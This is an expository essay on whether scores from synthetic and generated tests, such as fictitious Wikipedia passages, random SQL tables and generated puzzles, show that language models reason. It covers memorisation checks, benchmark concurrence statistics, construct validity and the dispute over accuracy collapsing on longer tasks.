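*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) does this with prose instead of tables. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. Every article also has ten fictitious versions, in which the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers are replaced. The invented names are pronounceable, and rules keep the text coherent so that, for example, nine injured and five dead still add up to the stated number of casualties. One question asks for the number of years from Velanthor's liberation to the creation of its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council". The passage gives 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11. An AI agent drafted the material, but people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers.

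All nine models did worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. Each loss was too large to be chance. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which nearly doubled its error rate.

Tighidet and colleagues then ran a check that ContraTable lacks. They counted how many of the wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions matched the answer for the original article. Only 1.0% to 3.2% did, depending on the model. They conclude that familiarity helps models reason, but that models rarely repeat a stored answer instead of reasoning.

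Nothing about "Velanthor" would remind a model of the real country, so a model that relied on memory would fail in some other way than by repeating the original facts. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a version that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Across the four models tested, again only 2.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers matched the original facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 307 wrong answers in this version and 325 when the names changed too, so the familiar names neither caused many extra errors nor helped it much.

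Another experiment changed a random subset of the names and numbers, so that true and false statements appeared together. Accuracy was lowest when half or more of them had changed, and in six of seven models it rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points when everything was fictitious. Any additional loss of accuracy from mixing familiar facts with false ones was therefore small compared with the loss from unfamiliar material.

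### Whether the two studies conflict

Both teams found that scores drop when the facts change, but they explain the drop differently. Wang and Liu attribute it largely to recall, while Tighidet and colleagues counted the recalled answers and found few. The count is better evidence for passages like those in MemoReason, but it may not apply to ContraTable.

The first is the kind of question. A model can probably recall the capital of France as a single stored fact, but it is much less likely to have stored the number of years between two events in an article. MemoReason includes questions that only require finding a stated fact, and at most 1% of the wrong answers to these matched the original. But Tighidet and colleagues report that figure only for passages with invented names. The version with real names, which is closest to ContraTable, covers only the reasoning questions.

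The other difference is plausibility. The rules in MemoReason keep new dates and numbers within a range around the true ones, so they are plausible, whereas "Madrid, capital of France" is plainly false. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contrary claim, and 33.7% when the contrary claim was plausible. A model that ignores implausible claims in this task may also ignore an implausible table cell when the correct answer depends on using it.

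Older studies of prose disagreed in a similar way. In a 2021 experiment, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models still gave their remembered answer 47% of the time. In a later experiment, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares the two and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A table cell is closer to the swapped name, since it states a value without supporting text.

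Wang and Liu could settle much of this with the answers they already have. Each question on the altered database has a known answer on the original database, so they only need to count how many wrong answers match the original ones. They would have to leave out yes/no questions, because when the correct answer has flipped, any wrong answer matches the original. They would also need a baseline for guessing. For example, football has six continental confederations, so a model that picks a wrong one at random has a one in five chance of picking the original.

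## Whether synthetic scores predict performance on real tables

People mostly care how well a model executes SQL over random strings because they want to predict how it would do on real tables, such as a company's sales figures or a table in a report. To see whether synthetic scores predict this, researchers usually give several models both kinds of test and check whether the models that do better on one also do better on the other.

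Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) named this property concurrence in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* Two benchmarks have high concurrence if they rank the same set of models or methods similarly.

### Two ways to calculate it

Suppose four models take a synthetic test and a real one.

| Model | Synthetic test | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% |
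| C | 30% | 45% |
| D | 60% | 85% |

Pearson's r measures how close the four points lie to a straight line, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relation. The average score is 30% on the synthetic test and 55% on the real one, so A is 20 points below average on the first and 15 below on the second. Multiplying these two distances gives 300. The products for B, C and D are 50, 0 and 900, so the four products total 1,250. Dividing this by the largest total that scores with this spread could produce (the square root of 1,400 × 1,250, or 1,323) gives an r of 0.94.

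Kendall's tau, which Safarzadeh and colleagues used to track accuracy across paraphrases, depends only on the order of the models. Four models make six pairs, and the two tests agree on the order of every pair except B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. As a rough guideline, Liu and colleagues count a tau above 0.8 as high concurrence.

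Removing model D lowers r from 0.94 to 0.50 and tau from 0.67 to 0.33. A high correlation can therefore come mostly from one model that is far better than the rest, even when scores on the tests are only weakly correlated among the others.

Two tests can also concur without being equally difficult. If every model scored 30 points lower on the real test, r and tau would stay the same, but model C would get 15% instead of 45%. A buyer could still use the synthetic test to choose between models, but could not tell from r and tau whether any of them was good enough.

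A high correlation also does not show that the two tests measure the same ability, because both scores may rise with model size and training, which improve performance on almost everything. Lei and colleagues report that the three sizes of LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) scored 23.8%, 30.9% and 41.3% on S3Eval's General setting. The same models scored 40.6%, 49.2% and 55.9% on WikiTableQuestions, the collection of English questions about Wikipedia tables. The scores would rise together even if SQL execution and table question answering used quite different skills.

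However, size alone does not guarantee a high correlation. Lei and colleagues also tried a simple retrieval task, in which the model gets a list of keys and values and must return the value for one key. Scores on this task correlated poorly with scores on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A synthetic test has to be hard enough to separate the models before its ranking of them can match another test's.

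### S3Eval's correlations

Lei and colleagues report an r of 0.991 and a tau of 0.936 between scores on S3Eval and WikiTableQuestions. A tau of 0.936 means that the two tests rank only about 3 in 100 pairs of models in opposite orders. They take these results and strong correlations with two other benchmarks as evidence that S3Eval is a robust stand-in for realistic reasoning tasks.

For the WikiTableQuestions comparison, though, S3Eval replaced its own queries with SQL queries that other researchers had written for the WikiTableQuestions questions, in order to match the difficulty. These queries name the columns of real Wikipedia tables, so the models presumably saw those tables too. In effect, each model executed an SQL version of the questions and separately answered the English version. The result is good evidence that the two tasks rank models alike when the questions are the same, but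 it is not evidence about random tables or generated queries.

Lei and colleagues also published scores for 29 models on WikiTableQuestions and on S3Eval-General, which does use generated queries. The two sets of scores correlate with an r of 0.93 and a tau of 0.82. Both are lower than the headline figures but still high, so the generated test ranks these models in much the same order as the real one.

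The models are easy to rank partly because they differ so much in ability. The weakest, StableLM-3B, scored 2.9% on S3Eval-General and 11.2% on WikiTableQuestions, while GPT-4 scored 63.1% and 70.8%. Almost any sensible test would put GPT-4 first. Someone choosing a model is more likely to compare models of similar strength, such as the seven that scored between 30% and 36% on S3Eval-General.

| Model | Type | S3Eval-General | WikiTableQuestions |
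|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | general | 34.3% | 55.7% |
| CodeLlama-13B | code | 35.7% | 49.9% |
| InternLM-20B | general | 32.3% | 49.4% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | general | 30.9% | 49.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | code | 34.2% | 44.9% |
| StarCoder-15B | code | 34.4% | 39.2% |
| StarCoder-7B | code | 32.4% | 33.3% |

Among these seven models, r is 0.15. Correlations shrink when the range is narrow, because there is less difference left to predict, so the low figure doesn't contradict the 0.93. But S3Eval-General would have been almost no help in choosing between these models for table question answering. Mistral-7B and StarCoder-15B differ by 0.1 points on the synthetic test and 16.5 points on the real one. A straight line fitted to all 29 models predicts about 46% for both, which is 10 points too low for Mistral and 7 too high for StarCoder. The line's typical error is about 6 points.

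Ten of the 29 models are code models, trained mainly on programs. S3Eval and WikiTableQuestions rank 37 pairs of models in opposite orders, and 28 of those pairs match a code model with a general one. In all 28, the code model did better on S3Eval and worse on WikiTableQuestions, probably because code models have seen more SQL, which helps them read a query but not an English question. S3Eval thus seems to measure familiarity with code as well as skill with tables, and the correlation across all models partly hides this.

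Lei and colleagues' comparisons with other benchmarks could not have revealed the pattern, because they plotted the two types of model separately. They compared the general models' S3Eval scores with BBH, and the code models' scores with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The published scores give a strong correlation for each group (r of about 0.97), even though BBH does not test tables. However, each comparison leaves out the models most likely to weaken the correlation. Even among the general models there are exceptions, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, which both scored 53.7% on BBH but 34.3% and 25.8%, respectively, on S3Eval-General.

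Lei and colleagues tested this more directly by having models execute SQL on both real and synthetic tables. They report that scores on the two were closely related, and that the synthetic queries were harder than the real ones on tables of similar length. This supports using random tables in place of real ones to test SQL execution, although the models in all these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier.

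### Generated tests that rank methods like SQuAD

The study by Liu and colleagues is older but much larger, and it deals with prose. They compared 32 question-answering benchmarks using 20 methods published between 2016 and 2020. Lei and colleagues prompted finished models, but Liu and colleagues trained each method from scratch or adapted it, using each benchmark's own training questions, and then tested it on that benchmark. They could therefore test whether methods that do better on one benchmark also do better on another. They tried six settings for each combination of method and benchmark, for a total of 3,840 training runs.

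Benchmarks written by people mostly produced similar rankings. Tau ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 between pairs of six such benchmarks, including one on numerical reasoning and one that requires combining facts from several passages. The main comparison was SQuAD, for which paid workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Cutting its training set from 88,000 questions to 20,000 hardly changed the ranking.

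The bAbI tasks, the simulated stories from 2015, had low concurrence with the human-written benchmarks. Nearly every method either solved a given task almost perfectly or did no better than guessing, so the scores gave little basis for ranking the methods. Liu and colleagues then built two synthetic benchmarks to find out what gives a generated test high concurrence.

FuzzySyntheticQA has passages of 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 68,000. To make a question, a program copies up to ten words around the answer, blanks out the answer, swaps some of the words for similar ones, shuffles them slightly and drops a few. A method can find the answer only by matching the garbled words to the passage. The benchmark ranked older methods much as SQuAD did, but not pretrained ones, which first learn from a large body of general text. Pretraining brings a large gain on SQuAD and none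 here. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia passages did not help (the rank correlation with SQuAD, tau, was −0.19), so the mismatch came from what the questions required, not from the nonsense text.

The other benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, is built from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. A passage is a string of facts such as "Mae Jemison worked for NASA", with names and relations randomly replaced by synonyms. The questions are facts with one part missing, and may replace "NASA" with "space agency" or turn "employer" into "employee". This benchmark had high concurrence with SQuAD for both kinds of method, although its passages and questions are not natural English. When Liu and colleagues removed the synonyms, all methods scored almost perfectly.

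These experiments suggest that a synthetic test predicts performance on a real one when both depend on the same skill, in this case recognising that different words refer to the same thing. Executing SQL over random strings requires far less of this skill than answering English questions about real tables. This may be another reason why S3Eval and WikiTableQuestions scores diverge for models of similar strength.

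*Dyna-bAbI* later made scores on bAbI correlate with scores on SQuAD. It trained 20 methods on seven of the original tasks, each of which teaches one or two skills, such as tracking objects or working out whom "he" refers to, and then tested them on stories that mix these skills. Tau with SQuAD ranged from −0.35 to 0.03 on the original tasks and was 0.78 on the mixed test, where r was 0.92. T5, a pretrained model, scored 99.8% on the original tasks and 62.7% on the mixed ones.

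The r of 0.92 depends heavily on the gap between pretrained and other methods, since the pretrained ones did far better on both tests. The published scores give an r of 0.75 among the ten pretrained methods and 0.48 among the nine others with scores on both tests. With groups this small, chance could have affected both values considerably. Still, the mixed test is better at showing that pretraining helps than at ranking methods within either group.

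### When synthetic tests disagree with everything

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) later found much lower agreement between tests of compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For instance, a model that has learned "jump" and "walk twice" should understand "jump twice". The researchers made 18 tests by dividing four datasets into training and test questions in various ways. They then ranked six methods on each test and calculated tau for all 153 pairs of tests.

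| Pair of tests | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Both from human-written datasets | 0.54 |
| Both from synthetic datasets | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7. All four datasets are supposed to test the same ability, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion about which method generalises best by choosing another dataset. Agreement was not much better between tests that defined compositionality in the same way. When models were trained on short examples and tested on long ones, for instance, tau between the datasets ranged from −0.09 to 0.54.

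Part of the disagreement is noise. Six methods make only 15 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.13. When Sun and colleagues repeated the same test with different random starting points, the average agreement between runs was only 0.76. Some tests also cannot rank the methods reliably. On one of them, T5 scored 95.0% and the other five methods scored between 0% and 0.4%, so the order of those five is mostly luck.

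The difference between 0.54 and 0.19 may also have more to do with how similar the tasks are than with whether a person or a program wrote the questions. In both human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, a model translates an English question into a database query, and the study divided both in the same four ways. Eight of the ten synthetic tests come from SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a list of actions. Of the four datasets, the other synthetic one, COGS, in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, agreed best with the others, at an average of 0.36.

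Sun and colleagues also replaced some words in three of the datasets with invented ones, such as random strings of letters. Accuracy fell sharply for the pretrained methods and hardly at all for the others, so the ranking changed. Tau between the original and altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery and 0.23 to 0.29 on SCAN. Meaningless names can therefore change which model looks best even when the questions stay the same, which is a concern for generators like S3Eval's.

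The methods in this study are even further from current models than those of Lei and colleagues. The most capable, T5 and BART, date from 2019 and 2020, and all six needed training on each dataset. The low figures are weak evidence of how today's models would rank, but they show that two tests with the same stated aim can give conflicting results.

### Real and generated tables in the same benchmark

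More recent scores come from HCT-QA, a benchmark by Ahmad and colleagues in which models ranging from early open ones to GPT-4.1 answered English questions about both real and generated tables.

Ahmad and colleagues report F1, which gives partial credit, and complete containment, which gives a point only if the reply includes every value in the reference answer. The reply can include extra values and still get the point. The figures below for real tables are averages over the four sources, weighted equally.

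| Model | F1, real | F1, generated | Complete, real | Complete, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.56 | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 58% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 57% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.46 | 48% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.39 | 48% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 29% | 12% |

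Every model in the table scored lower on the generated tables, and the drop was much larger for complete answers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the generated questions often require many more values, which gives a model more chances to miss one. They also capped replies at 256 tokens, which could have cut off some of the longest answers.

The models rank in mostly the same order on real and generated tables. Over all 25 text models, tau between the two is 0.91 for F1 and 0.81 for complete answers. These values are high given that the tables differ and the questions were written differently. They are also more relevant than S3Eval's, because the real and generated tests ask the same kind of English question. However, the models again range from very weak to strong, which makes agreement easier.

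The choice of score can still change which model a team picks. By complete answers, GPT-3.5 (28%) beats both Qwen3-32B (23%) and Qwen3-14B (16%) on generated tables, but it trails both by 13 points on real tables. A team that relied on complete answers on generated tables would therefore have picked the wrong model. By F1, both Qwen models score higher than GPT-3.5 on both kinds of table.

Ahmad and colleagues also trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of questions, and tested each copy on tables it had not seen.

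| Training questions | F1, real tables | F1, generated tables | F1, HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.538 |
| 7,867 about real tables | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.606 |
| 54,186 about generated tables | 0.471 | 0.879 | 0.561 |
| Both sets | 0.595 | 0.886 | 0.616 |

Training on generated tables raised the score on real tables by 0.12, so some of the practice carried over. It raised the score on generated tables by 0.55, over four times as much. The trained copy, at 0.88, beat GPT-4o's 0.56 on generated tables by a wide margin, but its 0.47 on real tables was far below GPT-4o's 0.69. (The comparison is approximate, because the copies were scored on a held-out fifth of the questions.)

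Before the training, a model's rank on generated tables could have been used to predict its rank on real ones, but afterwards that prediction would be badly wrong for this model. Concurrence therefore depends on which models are compared, and it can break down for a model trained on the generator's output. Since developers now commonly train on generated tasks, a correlation measured on older models may not hold for newer ones.

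The table also gives an idea of how useful generated questions are for training. They produced half as much gain on real tables as the real questions did, even though there were almost seven times as many of them. Adding them to the real questions changed the score by only 0.002. On HiTab, which was not a source for either training set, adding them raised the score by 0.01.

### Evidence from training

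A correlation across twenty-nine models could arise from differences in their size, training data, age and much else. An experiment like this one removes those differences by training one model and comparing it with a copy that did not get that training. If practice on task A improves the model on task B, something it learned from A must be useful for B.

Such an experiment cannot replace a correlation, though, because it measures whether practice transfers, not whether scores predict performance. Practice on arithmetic might improve a model's physics even if an arithmetic test were a poor way to rank models at physics, and a test might rank models well even if practising on it taught them nothing else.

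*TAPEX* provided early evidence of this kind by showing that training on SQL execution raised BART's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions. The most ambitious recent example is TableLong, a training method that Xie and colleagues designed to improve how models reason over long inputs of any kind, not just tables.

Xie and colleagues collected more than 10,000 real tables from BIRD, Spider and CoSQL, and added others that a language model had extracted from documents. Language models wrote SQL queries and matching English questions, and a database ran the queries to get the answers. The researchers dropped every question that a model always or never answered correctly, and trained models on the rest with reinforcement learning. They tested the trained models on seven long-input benchmarks, whose tasks include finding a fact in a long text, tracking variables and solving arithmetic problems.

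| Model before training | Average before | Average after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 40.12 | 48.36 | 8.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 36.14 | 45.07 | 8.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.40 | 45.34 | 4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 36.15 | 40.94 | 4.79 |

Averaged over all four models, the gain is 6.7 points. The 8.24% reported in the paper's summary is one model's average gain over the seven benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved on every benchmark, by between 3.4 and 12 points. Qwen2.5's gains were less uniform, and it lost 5.5 points on Oolong, a benchmark that requires combining information from across a long text.

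The trained DeepSeek model also improved on tests unrelated to tables or long inputs. It gained 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), 12 points on LiveCodeBench (programming problems), and 10 points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to about three problems.

Reinforcement learning on any suitable task might have had similar effects, and Xie and colleagues did not train the same models on prose for comparison. They do include Qwen-Long-L1, which another team trained from the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to reason over long documents. It averaged 38.59 on the seven benchmarks, slightly below the original DeepSeek model. This is only weak evidence that tables are especially good training material, because the two teams' methods differed in more than the data.

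TableLong is good evidence that practice with queries over tables can improve other abilities. Its relevance to whether synthetic scores predict performance on real tables is limited, because most of its tables were already real, with meaningful names and irregular data, so it tested generated questions more than generated tables.

In a variant closer to S3Eval, Xie and colleagues removed the meaning from the cells and used only simple instructions. The DeepSeek model's gain shrank from 8.24 points to 1.67, and training stopped helping after about 40 steps. They conclude from the remaining gain that the improvement comes mainly from the structure of tables, but the loss of four fifths of the gain suggests otherwise. Because they also simplified the instructions, it is unclear how much of the loss came from the meaningless cells.

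## From a score to a claim about reasoning

A company choosing a model only needs a score that predicts performance on its own tables. Saying that a model can reason about tables is a bigger claim, because nobody can observe reasoning directly. A score of 90% on generated queries supports that claim only if the test measures reasoning.

### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same problem with traits such as intelligence and anxiety. They call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the intended construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). No perfect measure of anxiety exists to check a questionnaire against, so they proposed that researchers state a theory of how anxiety relates to things they can observe, derive predictions from it, and see whether the questionnaire scores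 fit those predictions. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. Three of the properties it discusses matter most for generated tables. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of the ability. S3Eval uses one table at a time and leaves no cell empty, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that a model can handle joins or missing values. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, which is what studies of concurrence measure. It has discriminant validity if its scores agree less closely with scores on tests of different abilities.

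S3Eval has little discriminant validity as a test of skill with tables, because general models' scores on it agree closely with their scores on BBH, which is not a table test. The agreement could mean that S3Eval measures a broad reasoning ability, as Lei and colleagues hope, or that larger models do better on everything.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Psychologists often use latent factor models, which assume that a few hidden abilities produce many observed scores and estimate those abilities from how the scores vary together. When Kearns fitted such a model to a large set of public benchmark results, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for language-model size. Kearns then built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error.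 It fitted the data better, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a method based on the usual relation between size and performance. But even a well-estimated factor only describes a pattern in scores, so calling it "reasoning" requires further argument.

Few benchmark designers make that argument carefully. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, of which 18.5% concerned reasoning. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact match was at least part of the scoring in 81%. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.

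### Three meanings of reasoning

About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Reasoning" has at least three meanings in arguments about table tests.

| Meaning | What it requires on the `goods` table | How a researcher can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Right results on new cases | Correct totals for stock figures the model has never seen | Generate new tables |
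| Results that stay right when irrelevant things change | The same totals after someone shuffles the rows or renames the items | Compare matched versions of one question |
| A certain internal process | Picking out the rows that pass the filter, then adding their stock | Examine the model's working and its internal state |

A model can satisfy one of these without the others. It might add new numbers correctly but fail when the matching rows are far apart. It might also give stable answers through a process very different from the one a person would use.

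### The argument from success

A high score on a generator's questions invites the following argument:

1. The question is new to the model.
2. Answering it requires the operations in the query.
3. So a model that answers such questions correctly carries out those operations.
4. So the model can reason.

A table is almost certainly new to the model if the generator drew it after the model's training. The template may not be, and a model can improve by practising on a generator's problems, though S3Eval's fine-tuning test left open how far this carries over to new templates. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to this worry in *BeyondBench*, which generates problems for 44 kinds of task. They argue that a model that learns a general strategy from similar problems has learned something, and that only the recall of stored problems should be discounted. This seems right,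 since a pupil who has practised long division can divide. But the conclusion then covers only the kinds of problem the model practised.

A model can also treat a new question as if it were an old one. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one slightly to make it trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both take the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

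The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the trivial ones, often reusing steps from the harder solution. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, with football fans instead of chameleons. Every model did better on these, so the familiar wording caused at least some of the errors. A similar test for tables would take a common template and reverse one condition.

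If the generator allows a shortcut, a model can find the answer without performing the query's operations. The designer can check for this by writing programs that take the shortcut and measuring how well they score. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) did this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* for a generated puzzle about a hidden function. The function computes a list of terms from a string of zeros and ones and returns 1 if an odd number of the terms equal 1. The model gets the first terms of the list and a batch of inputs with their outputs, and has to find the next term. To do so, it must work out what the known terms contribute to each output and remove that contribution.

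Koplow and colleagues tested simple programs that had only some of this information, such as the examples without the known terms. On long lists these programs mostly failed, while a program with all the information still succeeded. An SQL generator could include similar programs that skip a clause or ignore the table. If these programs score near zero, the premise probably holds for that set of questions.

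A model may reach a correct answer without performing the intended operations. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026), models had to decide whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. In half of the questions, the generator had altered one necessary fact, so the statement was unprovable.

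On the longest proofs, with a depth of 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable statements. But the summary of its reasoning named the missing fact in only 34 of those 84 cases. Another 21 summaries wrongly identified provable facts as missing, 15 were vague, and 14 answers came with no reasoning. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the model may have found the missing fact more often.

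DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning is available, and its results are worse. It correctly rejected 91 unprovable statements but named the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. It also rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. Because it called almost everything unprovable, its 91% on the unprovable half of the test is not evidence of reasoning, and its score on both halves together was at most 47%.

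Yes-or-no questions are especially open to this problem. But if a model returns the right four-digit total for hundreds of queries on random tables, and the obvious shortcuts don't produce those totals, it must be doing something equivalent to selecting the right rows and adding their values. It need not follow the order of the clauses, since database software often rearranges the steps of a query to save time and people still say that it executes the query.

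Database software is also a problem for the last step of the argument. It gives correct results on new tables, is unaffected by row order when the query does not depend on it, and follows a definite process, yet few people would say that it reasons. Engineers built it for this one job, while a language model learned to execute queries along with thousands of other skills. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but an SQL execution test gives no direct evidence about those other skills.

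Success is therefore evidence that a model reasons in the sense of getting right results on new cases, for the kinds of query tested. It is evidence of stable results only if the researcher also varied the irrelevant features. Many models would fail that test, given how much scores change with the position of rows or, as in ContraTable, with the familiarity of the facts. Success is weak evidence about the model's internal process, beyond showing that it somehow computes the same function.

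### The argument from failure

People also argue in the other direction, from low scores:

1. The model had everything it needed to answer the question.
2. It solved short versions of the task but failed on longer ones.
3. A system that could reason would solve the longer ones too, because they only need more of the same steps.
4. So the model cannot reason.

The best-known case is a 2025 dispute about generated puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and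 agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is present.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks (31 moves). With about eight disks (255 moves), the reasoning models' accuracy fell toward zero. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

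Some of the puzzles had no solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so models scored zero on those puzzles whatever they answered. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated two of the puzzles, also reports that some starting positions were unsolvable. The revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper drops these cases but keeps the claim of collapse, because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves.

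Lawsen also argued that a long solution might not fit into the model's output. The language model Claude wrote most of this comment, and Malek and colleagues say that it began as a joke, though they consider some of its objections legitimate. One of these is that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 12-disk solution, and the collapse came before nine disks.

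The output limit cannot explain the main result. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to eight disks and found no answers cut short. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of space.

Benchmark designers can prevent both problems. Srivastava and colleagues use a solver program to confirm that each problem has a solution, accept every valid answer, and leave out problems whose shortest solution would not fit. Bean and colleagues recommend testing side skills separately. For a table test, a researcher could ask the model to copy 40 marked rows without filtering. If it cannot copy them, its failure to filter and list 40 rows is weak evidence that it cannot filter.

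### Many steps and small mistakes

Small mistakes can add up over many steps and make accuracy collapse without any loss of understanding. The failure argument is therefore also weakened by its assumption that a system able to reason can handle extra steps. The third column of the table below assumes that a model has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Solved, with 1% of moves wrong | Solved, if errors grow with length |
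|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 1% |

A constant error rate per move does not fit the puzzle results well. A rate high enough to stop most eight-disk attempts by about move 40 would also make nearly half of the 31-move attempts fail, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of those.

The last column uses a formula from Raju and Netrapalli (2026). *A Model of Errors in Transformers* suggests that small errors in attention add up over the length of a task and cause a wrong output when they cross a threshold. The formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can push the output. When q is 2, it simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. The table uses r = 0.0001 and counts length in moves. These values are illustrative, but they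 give the same pattern of near-perfect scores followed by a steep fall.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely, deviated in some and failed completely on one task. This makes their explanation a serious alternative to a collapse of reasoning. But many formulas with two adjustable parameters could fit a smooth decline, so the fit does not show that attention causes the decline. The formula also predicts only whether the whole task succeeds, so it does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

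Koplow and colleagues tested whether mistakes accumulate in another way. They gave the model the correct earlier terms and asked only for the next one, so mistakes in earlier answers could not carry over. Success still collapsed as the list grew, and it collapsed at shorter lengths for smaller models. But a longer list gives the model more known terms to remove, so small mistakes could still add up within a step.

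In the main test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, deeper proofs came with longer programs. To separate the number of steps from the amount of text, they also asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs.

| Proof depth | Accuracy, length grows with depth | Median tokens | Accuracy, same programs at every depth | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 133 | 86% | 2,604 |
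| 4 | 98% | 351 | 77% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 70% | 2,543 | 68% | 2,604 |

At depth 0, the extra text alone lowered the score by about 14 points. With the text held constant, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17 points.

The answer in this test is a single digit, which rules out answer length as an explanation. The reasoning budget is harder to rule out, since most models could write at most 64,000 tokens and the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. The other models' reasoning stopped getting longer as the problems got deeper, which suggests that they stopped reasoning early and guessed "unprovable". Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise the scores.

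### Where the dispute stands

Evidence since 2025 supports part of Shojaee and colleagues' claims. Without tools, models become less accurate as generated tasks get longer, well before their answers reach the output limit. Malek and colleagues found the same decline in word counting, logic and travel planning. OpenAI's o1 counted words almost perfectly in short paragraphs, but scored below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer ones. Newer models stay accurate on longer tasks but show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on Prolog proofs up to a depth of about 16, but scored 67% at depth 20, where guessing gives 50%.

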